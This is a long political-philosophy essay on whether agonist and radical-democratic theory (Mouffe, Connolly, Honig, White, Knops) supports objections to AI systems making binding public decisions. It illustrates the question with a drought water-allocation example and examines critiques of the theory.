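# Objections to agonism and radical democracy as critiques of AI rule

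## The agonist case against AI rule

Agonism, from the Greek *agon* (contest), is the view that conflict between opponents who accept each other's right to compete is permanent in democracy and good for it. It belongs to a wider family, radical democracy, whose theorists hold that democracy consists of continuing challenges to any established order. Agonism's best-known advocate, the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe, drew on Carl Schmitt and Claude Lefort and argued mainly against liberal philosophers who hoped that free discussion could bring citizens to agree. Similar ideas now serve as a case against AI rule, meaning government in which AI systems make binding public decisions rather than only advising the people who do. *Erasing Agonism* (2026), for instance, compares algorithmic governance with Hobbes's Leviathan, the all-powerful sovereign of seventeenth-century theory, and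 concludes that algorithmic governance suppresses contestation more than the Leviathan does.

Suppose farms, a city and a protected wetland share a river. In a normal year the farms draw 70 units of water, the city 35 and the wetland 35, but a drought leaves only 100. An AI system acts as the water authority. It measures rainfall and river flow better than any human office could, and its allocations bind everyone. It could cut all users by the same proportion, which gives the farms 50 and the city and the wetland 25 each. It could honour the oldest claims first, so that the farms keep their 70 and the city and the wetland get 15 each. Or it could protect households and wildlife by cutting only the farms, to 30. All three divisions use the same hydrology but reflect different views of what the water is for.

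### Mouffe's terms

The standard vocabulary comes from Mouffe's *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000). The paper distinguishes antagonism, a conflict between enemies who deny each other's right to take part, from agonism, a struggle between adversaries who fight each other's views but accept each other's right to defend them. The farmers' union and the city council are adversaries as long as each wants to win the hearing without barring the other from it. Adversaries share an allegiance to liberty and equality, which is also Mouffe's test for a legitimate opponent, but they keep fighting over what those principles require. Mouffe calls this a conflictual consensus. It tames hostility without removing it, and compromises only pause the conflict.

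Hegemony is a settlement that rests on power and exclusion but passes for neutral or natural. For example, old irrigation rights might seem natural three generations after somebody won them in a political fight. Mouffe (2023), in *On the Political, Public Space and the Possibility of a Critical Architecture*, grants that every society needs practices that people take for granted, since nobody can live with everything in flux. But she criticizes people who forget that such practices could have been otherwise.

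Depoliticization means treating a disputed choice about ends as a technical matter with a correct answer. Mouffe thinks this is already common without AI. In EUROPP's *Five minutes with Chantal Mouffe*, she describes most European countries as "post-political" because the centre-left and centre-right have settled into a consensus at the centre.

Other agonists and radical democrats would accept only parts of this. William Connolly, who draws on Nietzsche, asks opponents to show each other "agonistic respect", a virtue that grows out of their shared struggle for identity. Bonnie Honig values continually unsettling issues and identities more than building a new order. James Tully treats critical reasoning as part of social practices rather than a way to judge them from outside. Jacques Rancière reserves the word "politics" for emancipatory moments and calls the ordinary management of society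 "police".

The descriptions of Connolly and Honig come largely from Mouffe, their rival, in an interview with Oppelt (2014), *Thinking the World Politically*. She charges that both want agonism without antagonism. In the same interview, she uses "radical democracy" more narrowly than most, for a left-wing project of extending liberty and equality to more and more social relations. She treats agonism as an analytical model with no political programme of its own, so a conservative could accept the model, and with it the case against AI rule.

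### The argument in five steps

Assembled from these writings, the case runs as follows.

1. Political questions include conflicts about ends that reason cannot settle.
2. Every settlement therefore excludes someone and rests on power.
3. Legitimate rule keeps settlements open to challenge by adversaries.
4. AI rule must treat ends as settled and present its decisions as correct.
5. So AI rule is illegitimate.

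Premise 1 applies only to properly political conflicts, which force a choice between alternatives that reason alone cannot rank. Mouffe concedes in Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism* that many conflicts are not antagonistic. Engineers can work out how much water a leaking canal loses, but not whether a wetland has a claim of its own, apart from its uses to people. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas treats full rational agreement as an ideal that citizens can approach but will probably never reach, for the practical reason that they cannot quite put their particular interests aside. Mouffe considers such agreement impossible even in concept, because the particular ways of life that supposedly prevent it are what make discussion possible. If Mouffe is right, better data and smarter machines bring it no closer.

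Mouffe offers little support for so strong a thesis. She told Oppelt that she would never try to prove her basic picture of society, only argue that it explains things the rival picture cannot, such as right-wing populism. But premise 1 doesn't depend on that picture. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), a paper on how AI assistants should handle disagreement, reaches much the same conclusion from Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and the later John Rawls, none of them an agonist. Some disagreements persist even when the facts are agreed, because they are partly about which facts matter. The wetland's defenders may accurately count bird species while the farmers accurately count bankruptcies.

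Premise 2 depends on what "excludes" means. Mouffe means that every consensus is the temporary product of some group's dominance and leaves people out. This is a stronger claim than the trivial one that any decision rules out other options, which wrongs nobody. Fossen (2008), in *Agonistic Critiques of Liberalism*, separates two versions of the claim about power. On the strong version, any appeal to reason is just an expression of who is dominant, while on the weak version, reason is never free of power but keeps some critical force. The weak version is easier to defend, and Fossen thinks it may be enough for the agonists' purpose. Whoever decides how to divide the river can give reasons for the decision, but not reasons that every loser has to accept.

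The step to premise 3 is less secure. Fossen points out that agonists cannot tell which arrangements are bad just from the fact that power runs through all of them. They also need a value, and he finds two in their work. Mouffe, Connolly and Honig rely on emancipation, the continuing effort to expose and repair the harms of exclusion. David Owen, another agonist, relies on perfection, the cultivation of citizens' virtues and capacities. The two values lead to different objections to the water authority. An emancipatory agonist asks who has lost water or standing and has no way to fight back. A perfectionist would object even if nobody had lost any water, because people who never have to argue over the river get worse at governing themselves.

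Premise 4 is where AI comes in, and a little notation shows why agonists find it plausible. Let F, C and W be the benefits that farms, city and wetland get from their shares. To find the best division of 100 units, an optimizing system maximizes something like

a × F + b × C + c × W

where a, b and c are weights. Measurement can improve the estimates of F, C and W indefinitely. No quantity of river data fixes the weights, since they express how much a farm's survival counts against a heron's. Once the system runs, though, the public sees a single answer, and the weights sink out of sight behind it. Mouffe, following Jacques Derrida, denies that the outcome of a calculation is a decision at all: to decide is to choose where no calculation can settle the matter. She also insists that whoever closes a deliberation has shut out other possibilities and must not disown the choice by pointing to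 a general rule. "The model says 50" would be a way of disowning it.

That shows how AI rule could hide a choice about ends, but not that it must. Research on AI gives the stronger claim mixed support. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) supports half of the premise by arguing that making an AI system serve human values can never be purely technical, because somebody has to decide whose interests count. However, it proposes continuing institutional processes through which affected communities contest and reshape a system's objectives, and nothing obvious prevents a water authority from working under such a process. Some designers are even guided by agonism. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) traces the project of "contestable AI" to Mouffe's pluralism, and *Democracy as a Governance Algorithm* holds that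 algorithms are democratic only if the people they govern can interrupt and reconfigure them. If such systems work, premise 4 is false of at least some AI rule, and the conclusion fails for those cases.

### How talk about AI narrows choice

Depoliticization can begin before any AI governs. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, closely read 31 English-language blog posts, interviews, manifestos and papers on AI by prominent commentators on technology, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Thirteen came from enthusiasts, ten from people who feared catastrophe and five from critics of both camps. The other three presented several views.

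AI enthusiasts and catastrophists want opposite things but tell mostly the same story. In it, AI happens to "humanity" as a whole, which hides the conflict between the worker who loses a job and the investor who profits, and so gives people nothing to organise around. AI also seems to develop by itself, which hides its makers' responsibility and leaves citizens only the task of adapting. Economic assumptions narrow the debate further, because enthusiasts measure progress by market competition, while catastrophists ask for regulation to prevent extinction and neglect questions about labour. Finally, the story presents only one future and places it close at hand, which leaves no time for slow public decisions and favours whoever claims to be ready, usually the companies. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues conclude that such talk politicizes AI while stopping people from engaging with it politically.

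A close reading of hand-picked texts can show how a pattern works, but not how common it is or whether it changed any government's decision. Progress since publication has also overtaken the technical half of the article, which doubted that language models could do much beyond what their training data covered and treated talk of rapid progress as poorly founded. This weakens one of the article's political points as well, because urgency is hard to dismiss as a rhetorical device when progress really is fast. Still, the agonist complaint stands, because the speed of progress does not settle what to do about it or who should bear the burden.

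### Two neighbouring arguments

People who object to government by algorithm often do so on grounds other than agonism, most commonly opacity. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind public decisions, and so structure and constrain what people in the system can do. The term covers far more than AI rule, because a system can be an algocracy whether humans are in the loop (nothing happens without their command), on the loop (they can override the machine) or out of it altogether. Danaher borrows this distinction from the debate on military drones.

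He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces both. Trade secrecy hides some systems, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to explain, and new algorithms are built on old ones until nobody can follow the whole. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only through the violations of rights and duties it leads to, and that those duties seem not to bind algorithms in the way they bind officials.

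The agonist objection does not depend on whether people can understand an AI's rulings. Suppose that the water authority published its code and explained each ruling plainly. That would resolve Danaher's worry about comprehension, but the agonist objection would be just as strong, because a clear ruling can still present a contested choice as the right answer.

The other neighbouring argument is that AI is incapable of politics. Innerarity (2023) argues in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* that algorithms need clear categories and well-defined problems, while political problems are ambiguous and their objectives disputed, so AI could take over political decisions only by making them badly. His picture of AI as binary logic and "if… then" rules does not fit current language models, which routinely handle ambiguous requests and context. A better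 part of his case does not depend on what machines can do. He writes that politics begins when everyone knows all there is to know and it is still not clear what to do, and that a democratic decision then gets its authority from the people's authorization rather than its quality. The agonist argument has the same advantage, because it applies to the water authority however competent it is.

### Three targets

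AI can play very different roles in public life, and critics often fail to distinguish them. One role is to govern. The water authority, as described above, has this role because its shares are binding and no elected body chose the weights or can change them. The five-step argument properly applies to this role.

Another is AI that administers under an elected government. Suppose a regional assembly votes to put households first and guarantee the wetland a minimum, and software then works out the monthly releases, which the assembly can overturn. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) defends roughly this division of labour, arguing that algorithms should assist political decision-makers and not replace them, since the final decision belongs to the sovereign people. Premise 4 does not fully apply here, because politicians still choose the ends. But it can come to apply if the assembly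 approves every recommendation unread, or cannot follow the system well enough to second-guess it. The assembly has then given up control of the weights without voting to do so.

The third is AI mediation, in which a system helps people who disagree to find or draft a shared position. In this case, the AI would propose wording that farmers, residents and conservationists might all sign, much as the Habermas Machine drafts group statements for participants to endorse. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) distinguishes this task from pulling opinions towards the middle. Mediation binds nobody, so the argument against AI rule does not apply to it. Agonists may still distrust it because of premise 2, since an agreed text can hide the losing side's case more thoroughly than a lost vote does. But that is an objection to consensus, and it applies equally to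 a human mediator.

### Where the objections strike

Experiments in which AI mediation brought people's views closer together challenge premise 1. If fair discussion shrinks disagreements about ends, reason may be able to resolve more of them than Mouffe supposes. Whether anyone may legitimately shrink disagreements this way is a question for premise 2, which claims that every settlement involves exclusion. An agreement that everyone freely reached would be a difficult case for that claim.

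Another objection to premise 2 is that agonists depend on the consensus they deny. It is aimed mainly at Mouffe, who holds that political adversaries must already agree on liberty and equality. It applies less to theorists such as Honig and Connolly, who require less common ground.

Premise 3 attracts the most criticism. Some critics say agonists have no sound way to tell an adversary from an enemy, so "open to challenge by adversaries" has no definite meaning. Others say agonists romanticize conflict, and cite research on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Still others find that agonists say little about which institutions would keep a settlement open.

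Only the objection to premise 4 is specifically about AI, and it applies equally to every agonist. It is also the objection an agonist could concede with the least damage. If an AI authority can keep its weights open to challenge, premises 1 to 3 still hold, but they become demands on AI rule instead of grounds for rejecting it.

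## Who counts as a legitimate opponent

Under premise 3 of the agonist case, rulers must keep settlements open to challenge by adversaries. If agonists cannot say who counts as an adversary, they will struggle to say whom the water authority has wrongly excluded. This is mainly a problem for Mouffe, who divides opponents into adversaries and enemies, but William Connolly and Bonnie Honig face a milder form of it.

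### Mouffe's test

Mouffe calls an adversary "a legitimate enemy", someone who shares the allegiance to liberty and equality but interprets those principles differently. People who reject the principles remain enemies. She thinks argument will not settle disagreements between adversaries, and that changing sides is a kind of conversion, like a scientist's adoption of a new paradigm.

Boonen (2020), in *At the Outer Limits of Democratic Division*, finds two requirements in this test. The substantive one is allegiance to the liberty and equality of all, so a party that denies women equal political rights fails it. The formal one is that people must accept that others who share these principles but interpret them differently are entitled to defend their interpretation. Boonen also quotes a later passage in which Mouffe excludes demands that challenge the institutions that constitute democracy.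 This looks like a further requirement, since a person can be devoted to liberty and equality and still want to replace parliament.

The formal requirement is the vaguest. Militant suffragettes were more committed to equality than the governments they fought, but they also smashed windows and heckled their opponents, and Boonen doubts that Mouffe's test properly accommodates them. Mouffe describes riots as blind violence. She blames the lack of channels for dissent rather than the rioters, but she gives riots no democratic role. Boonen thinks she dismisses them too quickly. A theory that values conflict should be able to distinguish a riot against police violence, which may contest a real subordination, from a riot against a minority, which enforces one.

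### Too thin or too thick

The substantive requirement leads to a dilemma.

1. People who disagree about liberty and equality also disagree about which views honour them.
2. If it is enough to profess the principles, almost anyone qualifies as an adversary.
3. If it is not enough, somebody has to rule out some readings of the principles as mistaken.
4. Such a ruling does the work of John Rawls's "reasonable" citizen, which agonists reject as exclusion in disguise.
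5. So agonists must either admit almost everyone or do what they condemn.

Aytac, in *On the limits of the political*, shows how many groups would pass a test that only requires opponents to accept liberty and equality. Campaigners who blame the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine for autism do not reject either value. The South African government did not appear to reject them either when it supported people who played down the link between HIV and AIDS. Populists who claim that oppressing women is the essence of Islam even present themselves as defenders of equality. Agonists could also require respect for science, but science deniers claim to respect it and cite their own experts. To call this a misuse of the word "science", agonists need a standard of correct use that is not itself a product of political struggle, and on Aytac's reading Mouffe's theory does not allow one.

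His remedy borrows from Wittgenstein, one of Mouffe's own sources, and from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. A word's meaning depends on how a community uses it in its practices, which may differ from what a speaker thinks it means. Science works through peer review, replication and statistical rigour, so someone who calls whatever he finds convincing "scientific truth" is misusing the term. The remedy requires giving up Mouffe's thesis that social reality is entirely political.

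This standard seems to work better for "science" than for "equality". When no woman could vote, the established use of "citizen" left women out, so by that standard the suffragettes were misusing the word. Aytac could reply that other parts of the same practice pointed towards including women. But then somebody has to decide which parts count, which is the dispute the standard was supposed to settle.

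On the thick side of the dilemma, Mouffe's "allegiance to liberty and equality" has enough content to exclude Aytac's populists, but it would then exclude much the same people as the American liberal philosopher John Rawls does. Rawls's follower Joshua Cohen calls citizens reasonable if they defend institutions with considerations that others, as free and equal, have reason to accept. *The limits of John Rawls's pluralism* (Mouffe 2005) objects that Rawls hides a political decision by presenting the line between legitimate and illegitimate views as dictated by rationality and morality. But *Between conflict and consensus* (Horváth 2018) concludes that Mouffe herself ends up with a consensus over democracy's basic values and puts enemies outside democratic politics. *Realismo polemico* (Del Lucchese 2021) similarly objects that she brings back a division between acceptable and unacceptable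 conflicts.

Mouffe can escape the charge of hypocrisy, because she has never objected to exclusion as such, only to disguising it. She grants that democracies must limit which confrontations they treat as legitimate, and the necessity of exclusion is one of her themes in the interview *Radical democracy, agonism and the limits of pluralism*. But an exclusion that is openly acknowledged may still be unjustified. Rawls can tell excluded people, rightly or wrongly, that they have reason to accept the line, whereas Mouffe can tell them only that her side holds to liberty and equality and has drawn the line here.

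### Where antagonism begins

The political theorists Eva Erman and Ferdinando Menga are among the critics who find Mouffe's distinction between agonism and antagonism unclear. On her account, democratic politics only tames antagonism, so agonism still contains some hostility. She does not say how much hostility makes a conflict antagonistic, or explain in any detail how agonism escalates into antagonism. Suppose the farmers' union pickets the city council, then blockades the pumping station, then threatens the engineers' families. The picket is agonism and the threats are antagonism, but Mouffe gives no rule for classifying the blockade.

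Menga (2016), in *The Ethics of Democratic Conflict and the Transgression of Politico-Legal Boundaries*, traces the problem to Mouffe's debt to Carl Schmitt. For Menga, democratic conflict depends on accepting that any political order could have been otherwise, and he thinks this is incompatible with Schmitt's view of conflict, which is absolute. Menga would keep agonism and drop antagonism. As a source of radical challenge, he turns to Hannah Arendt's "natality", the human capacity to begin something new, and Hans Lindahl's "a-legality", which describes acts that question how a legal order draws its boundaries.

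The vagueness of the line between opponent and enemy is not a serious fault by itself. Officials can declare a drought even though nobody can name the day on which the dry spell became one. It matters more who decides that opposition has turned into enmity, because a government with that power has a strong motive to decide early.

One way to limit that discretion is to use a test other than how hostile people feel. Boonen takes one from Étienne Balibar, a French radical democrat, who considers violence "extreme" when it destroys its victims' capacity to act politically. Extermination does this, but so do economic arrangements that leave people homeless or without vital medicines. Conflict that stops short of this may be dangerous and still extend citizenship to people who lacked it. By this test, the blockade is acceptable, but a campaign of terror that left the townspeople unable to take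 part in politics would not be. People would still disagree about cases in between, but they would be arguing about what a conflict does to people rather than how hostile anyone feels.

### Why keep a costly rule?

The political theorist Stephen White raises a different objection, about motive. Mouffe adopts Schmitt's view that politics is fundamentally a struggle between friends and enemies, but she also asks citizens to respect shared rules. White sees no reason why somebody who really held that view would keep respecting the rules once doing so put them at a disadvantage. Schmitt compared the European powers of earlier centuries to men of honour fighting a duel. White replies that honour and equal status restrained the duellists, and that enmity would not have done so. A duellist who cared above all about defeating his enemy would fire just before the signal, when the dropped handkerchief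 had not yet hit the ground.

White calls this kind of agonism "imperializing", because the need to subdue enemies overrides every other value. He contrasts it with "tempered" agonism, named after the process that makes metal more resilient, in which democratic norms still matter to some degree even when they help the other side. He places Mouffe and Schmitt in the first group, and Connolly and Honig in the second. Mouffe's faith in liberal-democratic institutions does not reassure him, since the people who staff them could share the friend–enemy outlook. His example is the attempt to overturn the 2020 US presidential election. Courts and state election officials held firm, but he thinks the attempt came close to succeeding.

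In *The Two Faces of Democracy*, a 2023 book that reuses part of White's earlier work, Scudder and White extend the warning to the left. The two faces are public deliberation and resistance to injustice, which they compare to different expressions of a single person. They cite a 2019 magazine article about Democrats who wanted to meet the right's antagonistic politics with their own. They support resistance, but ask whether even justified resistance might weaken people's commitment to democratic norms.

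White's argument is strong against anyone who regards defeating enemies as the purpose of politics. It is weaker against Mouffe, who uses "the political" for the ever-present possibility of antagonism and "politics" for the practices that contain it. On her account, that possibility is a reason to maintain those practices. White also understates what Mouffe offers. In her 2000 paper, Mouffe relies on institutions but also argues that people become loyal to democracy through practices and passions with which they identify.

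Even so, she has explained how loyalty arises, but not why citizens should stay loyal when doing so means their side loses an election. The American example does not settle the matter for White either. People may talk of friends and enemies because they already want to win by any means. In that case, the outlook is a symptom of that desire, and correcting it would change little.

### Agonistic respect and equal voice

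Connolly starts from the idea that people know who they are partly by contrast with what they are not. Because they are mortal and insecure, they tend to resent this dependence on others, and resentment can lead them to see someone who is merely different as a threatening "other". Unlike Schmitt, Connolly thinks people can learn to resist this temptation. Agonistic respect is the cultivated habit of holding back the hostile reaction and staying open to opponents while continuing to contest their views. Connolly thinks this receptiveness is more fundamental than justice.

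White reads Connolly's respect as ultimately respect for "becoming", the continual emergence of new forms of life, in a rainforest as much as in a person. If so, my opponent has no special standing to tell me that I have misunderstood what respect requires. A society of warriors could also pass Connolly's test by fighting constantly and despising nobody, yet still rank people by their victories.

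Honig has a similar problem. She admires excluded groups who "take" rights that established procedures deny them. But the armed groups that tried to take back the streets of American cities from anti-racist protesters in 2020 could describe themselves the same way. Both theorists would reject these readings, but White objects that they have to borrow from theories of justice to do so.

White's repair is to build the missing value in from the start. He calls it the moral equality of voice, meaning that each person has standing to say no to the norms that govern them and to demand a justification from those who find the norms unproblematic. The idea comes from Jürgen Habermas, but White puts more emphasis on the refusal that begins a discussion than on the agreement that might end it. This principle lets him distinguish activists who pull down a Confederate statue, after decades without a fair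 hearing, from armed men who come to drive those activists away. The more seriously people violate others' equal voice, the stronger the grounds for opposing them, by force if necessary. That helps with the threshold objection, because conflicts also escalate by degrees.

Agonists may suspect that equal voice brings back Rawls's reasonable citizen under another name. White admits that equal voice is an abstract universal and that it closes off some possibilities. But it asks less than Rawls does, at least of the person who objects. A citizen has standing to refuse a norm even for reasons that nobody else would accept. Many agonists will find the matching duty, to answer objectors with persuasive arguments, too close to Habermas. They could accept the standing to object without accepting that the exchange must aim at persuasion. In either version, equal voice gives citizens a reason to keep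 a burdensome rule, though it cannot guarantee that they will act on that reason.

### Three cases

The first case is a party that would abolish elections after winning one. It may profess liberty and equality, and say that a united people doesn't need rival parties. Only the thinnest reading of Mouffe's test would accept it as an adversary. The party fails the formal requirement because it would end its opponents' right to defend their views. It also attacks an institution on which democracy depends, and plainly violates equal voice.

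The remaining difficulties are practical. Before the party wins, others can judge it only by its plan, which it may deny and its rivals have an interest in exaggerating. Calling the party an "enemy" also doesn't settle whether other citizens may ban it, refuse to form coalitions with it or only campaign harder against it. Aytac's way of excluding science deniers, for example, is much milder than a ban. Deniers would get less media coverage than scientists, who would continue to meet hesitant members of the public in local forums.

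A party that accepts elections but denies a minority equal standing is harder to classify. If it openly says that members of the minority are worth less, it fails Mouffe's substantive requirement. More often it will say that the minority is the real threat to equality, and then someone has to judge whether that is a possible interpretation of the principle. Under the equal voice criterion, the answer depends on the party's programme. Taking away the minority's vote or right to protest would violate the criterion. If the party left these rights intact but gave the minority's villages less water, the villagers could still object, and the party might count as an adversary with an unjust policy. Connolly would condemn both programmes for turning difference into otherness. His verdict is attractive here because a permanent minority can have a voice in every election and still always lose.

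In the last case, a movement runs candidates for the river region's assembly who want an AI to govern everything, not just the water. They sincerely believe in liberty and equality, and argue that officials favour their friends while the AI would treat everyone alike. They debate their opponents and accept defeat when they lose. They meet Mouffe's substantive and formal requirements, so they count as adversaries.

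Whether the movement also threatens democracy's constitutive institutions depends on the terms of the transfer. If voters can take the power back at the next election, the movement is proposing a way of governing that citizens can try and then abandon. If they cannot, the result is much like the first case, except that the movement's own members lose their say along with everyone else.

That exception shows a weakness in appealing to equality alone, since people are still equal when none of them has a say. White's idea avoids this problem because it gives each person standing to refuse, and someone without that standing still lacks it when everyone else does too. The vote that created the system would not make up for the loss, because some people voted against it and others were too young to vote or not yet born.

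It would still be odd to treat the campaigners as enemies for asking their neighbours to vote with them. The aim should be to prevent a transfer that nobody can reverse. This suggests judging acts instead of people, by whether those subject to an act could still object afterwards and have it undone. The party in the first case may then campaign, but may not cancel the next election. Citizens would avoid much of the thin-or-thick dilemma, since they would not have to judge whose allegiance to equality is sincere or whose reading is correct. However, a party bent on ending elections can prepare lawfully for years, and by the time it acts, nobody may be strong enough to stop it.

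### Disputing the boundary

Mouffe replies to the dilemma that the boundary is political and should stay open to dispute. This has some merit, since people who believe the boundary follows from reason have little cause to reconsider it. But it is unclear who may take part in the dispute. If only adversaries may, the excluded have no say in their own exclusion, and if everyone may, enemies take part in the most important argument of all. The best answer is probably to let everyone argue about the boundary while it continues to limit what the winners can do. Mouffe could accept this, but she would then be giving even enemies a say simply because they live under the rules.

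Agonists can also reply that deliberative democrats face the same problem. Deliberative democrats hold that public decisions are legitimate when citizens can justify them through reasons exchanged as free equals. They too must decide who may join the exchange. Seyla Benhabib, a follower of Habermas, would admit any excluded person who can justifiably show that a norm affects them, but somebody has to judge whether they have shown it. Boomsma (2018), in *The Pluralism of Agonistic Pluralism*, notes that Habermas lets citizens challenge everything except the conditions of rational discussion. He concludes that Erman and other deliberative critics have not refuted Mouffe, but that accepting her basic distinctions is ultimately a matter of conviction. So this objection gives no reason to prefer deliberation to agonism, because both still need a way to decide whom to include.

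The case against AI rule does not need a complete theory of enemies. The farmers, the council and the conservationists pass every version of the test, yet none of them can change the water authority's decisions, so an agonist can say whom the authority excludes without first deciding what to do about fascists. But to call the exclusion wrong, she needs a value such as equal voice, because, as Fossen pointed out, the mere presence of power does not distinguish good arrangements from bad ones. Premise 3 would therefore be better stated as a demand that rulers keep settlements open to challenge by everyone subject to them. Connolly and Honig could easily accept that change. Mouffe would have to make the right to be heard depend less on being an adversary, though she could still call equality a political commitment rather than a command of reason.

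The problem of enemies comes back if the AI decides who gets a hearing. Suppose the water authority accepts appeals but filters out those it classifies as abusive or as denying the drought. It would then be drawing the line between adversary and enemy, and the people it filtered out could not use the appeals process to contest that line. A human official might draw the line just as badly. In either case, agonists have grounds to insist that the people filtered out be able to challenge the filter, and that whoever defends it admit to having made a political choice.

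## Whether agonism depends on the consensus it denies

Mouffe holds that citizens can never reach a fully rational consensus, but also that adversaries must already agree on liberty and equality. Several deliberative democrats think these claims are inconsistent. If they are right, the objection casts doubt on premise 1 of the agonist case, that reason cannot settle some conflicts about ends, and premise 2, that every settlement excludes someone and rests on power.

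### Arguing that argument has limits

A performative contradiction occurs when the act of saying something conflicts with what the speaker says, as when someone says "I am not speaking."

Andrew Knops first made this objection to Mouffe in 2007 and restates it in *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation* (2012). Mouffe claims that universal rational consensus is impossible even in principle. She applies the claim to all politics, addresses it to every reader and supports it with reasons. Knops argues that in doing so she treats rational agreement among everyone as possible, at least about this claim. Fives (2009), in *Reasonable, agonistic, or good?*, also finds a contradiction, and adds that agonism is relativist and "immoralist". If every standard belongs to a particular way of life, agonists have no standard by which to call democracy better than its rivals.

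Whether Mouffe contradicts herself depends on what she says people cannot reach consensus about. Everyone, including the fans, could accept that no discussion will ever make everyone support the same football team. Everybody along the river could likewise agree that reason cannot rank a farm's survival against a heron's. They would then have a rational consensus about the limits of rational consensus, which is coherent because a claim about what argument can achieve does not itself allocate any water. Premise 1 is also a claim about what argument can achieve.

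Mouffe has more difficulty answering Knops's charge, because she often claims more than premise 1 does. On Boomsma's reading, she thinks that whatever passes for rational expresses some group's hegemony. That would include her own arguments, which would then express only her side's hope of winning and give a reader no reason to believe them. So Knops's charge works against the strong version of the claim about power that Fossen identified, on which appeals to reason merely express dominance, but not against the weak version.

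Even against the strong version, the charge proves less than Knops wants. Arguing that no argument has ever changed anyone's mind would be foolish, but the claim could still be true. Knops also relies on Habermas's view that to assert something is to claim that everyone could accept it for good reasons, but many people who argue about politics seem to claim less. A campaigner can give reasons in the hope of winning a majority, without supposing that even ideal discussion would persuade everyone.

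Knops uses the same method to defend deliberation. Following Habermas, he argues that nobody can challenge people's freedom to make assertions without exercising that freedom, so defending it requires no particular view of the good life. Fives doubts that liberals can do without such a view. They claim to be impartial between ways of life, yet they expect citizens to be reasonable and respect each other, which he thinks they should openly defend as virtues. Fives seems right, because a censor can assert without contradiction that only censors should be free to make assertions. Deliberative democrats, like agonists, need a value such as equality to object to the censor.

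### Agonism as one more hegemony

Knops also objected in 2007 that agonism needs a consensus of its own, on democratic principles and on what counts as oppression. The political theorist Fuat Gürsözlü replied in 2009 that this objection misunderstands hegemony. By Knops's account of the reply, Mouffe holds that agreement on democratic values creates a hegemony that excludes democracy's enemies, and she never presents that agreement as neutral. She thinks nobody can abolish power, so she wants it to take more democratic forms. Her supporters promote this hegemony by appealing to passions and building political identities, and only partly by giving reasons. Tryggvason's *Democratic Education and Agonism* follows Gürsözlü and argues that deliberative theory cannot absorb Mouffe's agonism.

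The reply refutes the objection about shared values. A politician who says that all parties, including her own, are partisan can still ask for votes. But as Knops points out, Gürsözlü does not address the performative contradiction.

Knops then tries to use the reply against Mouffe. He argues that if a hegemony can contain partial agreement, some agreements must be less partial than others. There could then, in principle, be a least partial agreement, which would be a universal consensus that covers everyone's interests. This last step fails because the least partial agreement may still exclude somebody. The river region could compare a hundred possible plans and choose the one that excluded the fewest people, and that plan could still exclude the downstream eel fishers.

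Knops has a better argument about how agonists could recognize a hegemony. A hegemony hides its partiality, so the critic needs some way to measure it. If the city council expects farmers to accept money for their lost water and they refuse, the council learns that it misunderstood them. To find out how, it has to ask what the farmers value that money cannot replace, then check whether its new understanding better predicts their next response. Knops concludes that exposing a hegemony and building a less partial consensus are the same process. He would keep agonism as a theory of the moment in deliberation when differences become apparent.

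Knops makes the two theories look more alike than they are by treating mutual prediction as agreement. The council could learn to predict every word the farmers will say and still vote to take their water. Better understanding shows the winners how a settlement harms the losers, but it does not make the losers consent. Agonists can take from Knops a method for showing that a particular settlement is hegemonic, which they need if "hegemonic" is to be a criticism.

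### What enemies have in common

Mouffe says that adversaries share a "common symbolic space" and enemies do not. Eva Erman, in a 2009 article that Boomsma examines, answers that every conflict depends on "some shared idea of what is at stake". The farmers and the council cannot fight over the river unless both sides know that they are fighting over it. Erman thinks this shared understanding comes from deliberation, by which she means speech that makes claims whose validity others can assess. On her account, deliberation makes conflict possible, so a theory that puts conflict first gets the order wrong.

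Erman is right that enemies have something in common, since even hostile armies may know that they both want the same bridge. Boomsma suggests on Mouffe's behalf that enemies lack only a shared *political* space, meaning they understand each other but do not accept the same principles. Mouffe could accept this amendment with little change to her view, but it leaves open the separate question of where agonism turns into antagonism.

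This does not affect Premise 1, because people who agree on the question may still disagree on the answer. Two bidders at an auction, for example, agree exactly about what is at stake but still compete for it. The shared understanding also does not have to come from an exchange of reasons. Two villages that have spent generations breaking each other's sluice gates may know from that history that they are fighting over water.

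Some opponents share even less than this. Dryzek and Niemeyer's *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* describes a forum on HIV and AIDS policy in Colorado where a gay activist refused to go on until the group had discussed treating AIDS as a public health issue instead of a moral one. The fundamentalist Christians in the room saw it as entirely a moral issue. Both sides wanted less suffering and death, but each rejected the other's account of what they were arguing about. The consensus that Erman finds beneath every conflict can evidently be very thin.

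Erman's more promising objection is that nobody can know in advance that a given conflict is ineradicable, because identities and aims change as people argue. This counts against anyone who says that farmers and conservationists will always be at odds. But Mouffe says only that antagonism is always *possible*, and it is hard to see what could count against that.

### Agreements that never count

The drawback of this security is that no agreement, however wide or lasting, would count against Mouffe's thesis. Her *Agonistic Representative Democracy in Europe* describes a "radical negativity" that nobody can overcome and a society that is always necessarily divided. Her essay *Democratic Politics and Conflict* treats the same negativity as basic to the nature of politics. If the river's users quarrel for thirty years, that fits the theory. If they all gladly sign a plan, then under the theory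 the plan is a hegemony and must disadvantage somebody. If nobody can find this person, a defender can still say that antagonism may break out next year.

A thesis that no observation could refute can still be true, as mathematical theorems are, but mathematicians prove their theorems. Mouffe relies instead on how well her picture of society explains events such as the rise of right-wing populism. The rise of populism gives little support to a picture that would have fitted its decline equally well. Her more specific suggestion, that voters turn to populists when the main parties become too alike, could be tested against election results, and it doesn't depend on any claim about all possible societies.

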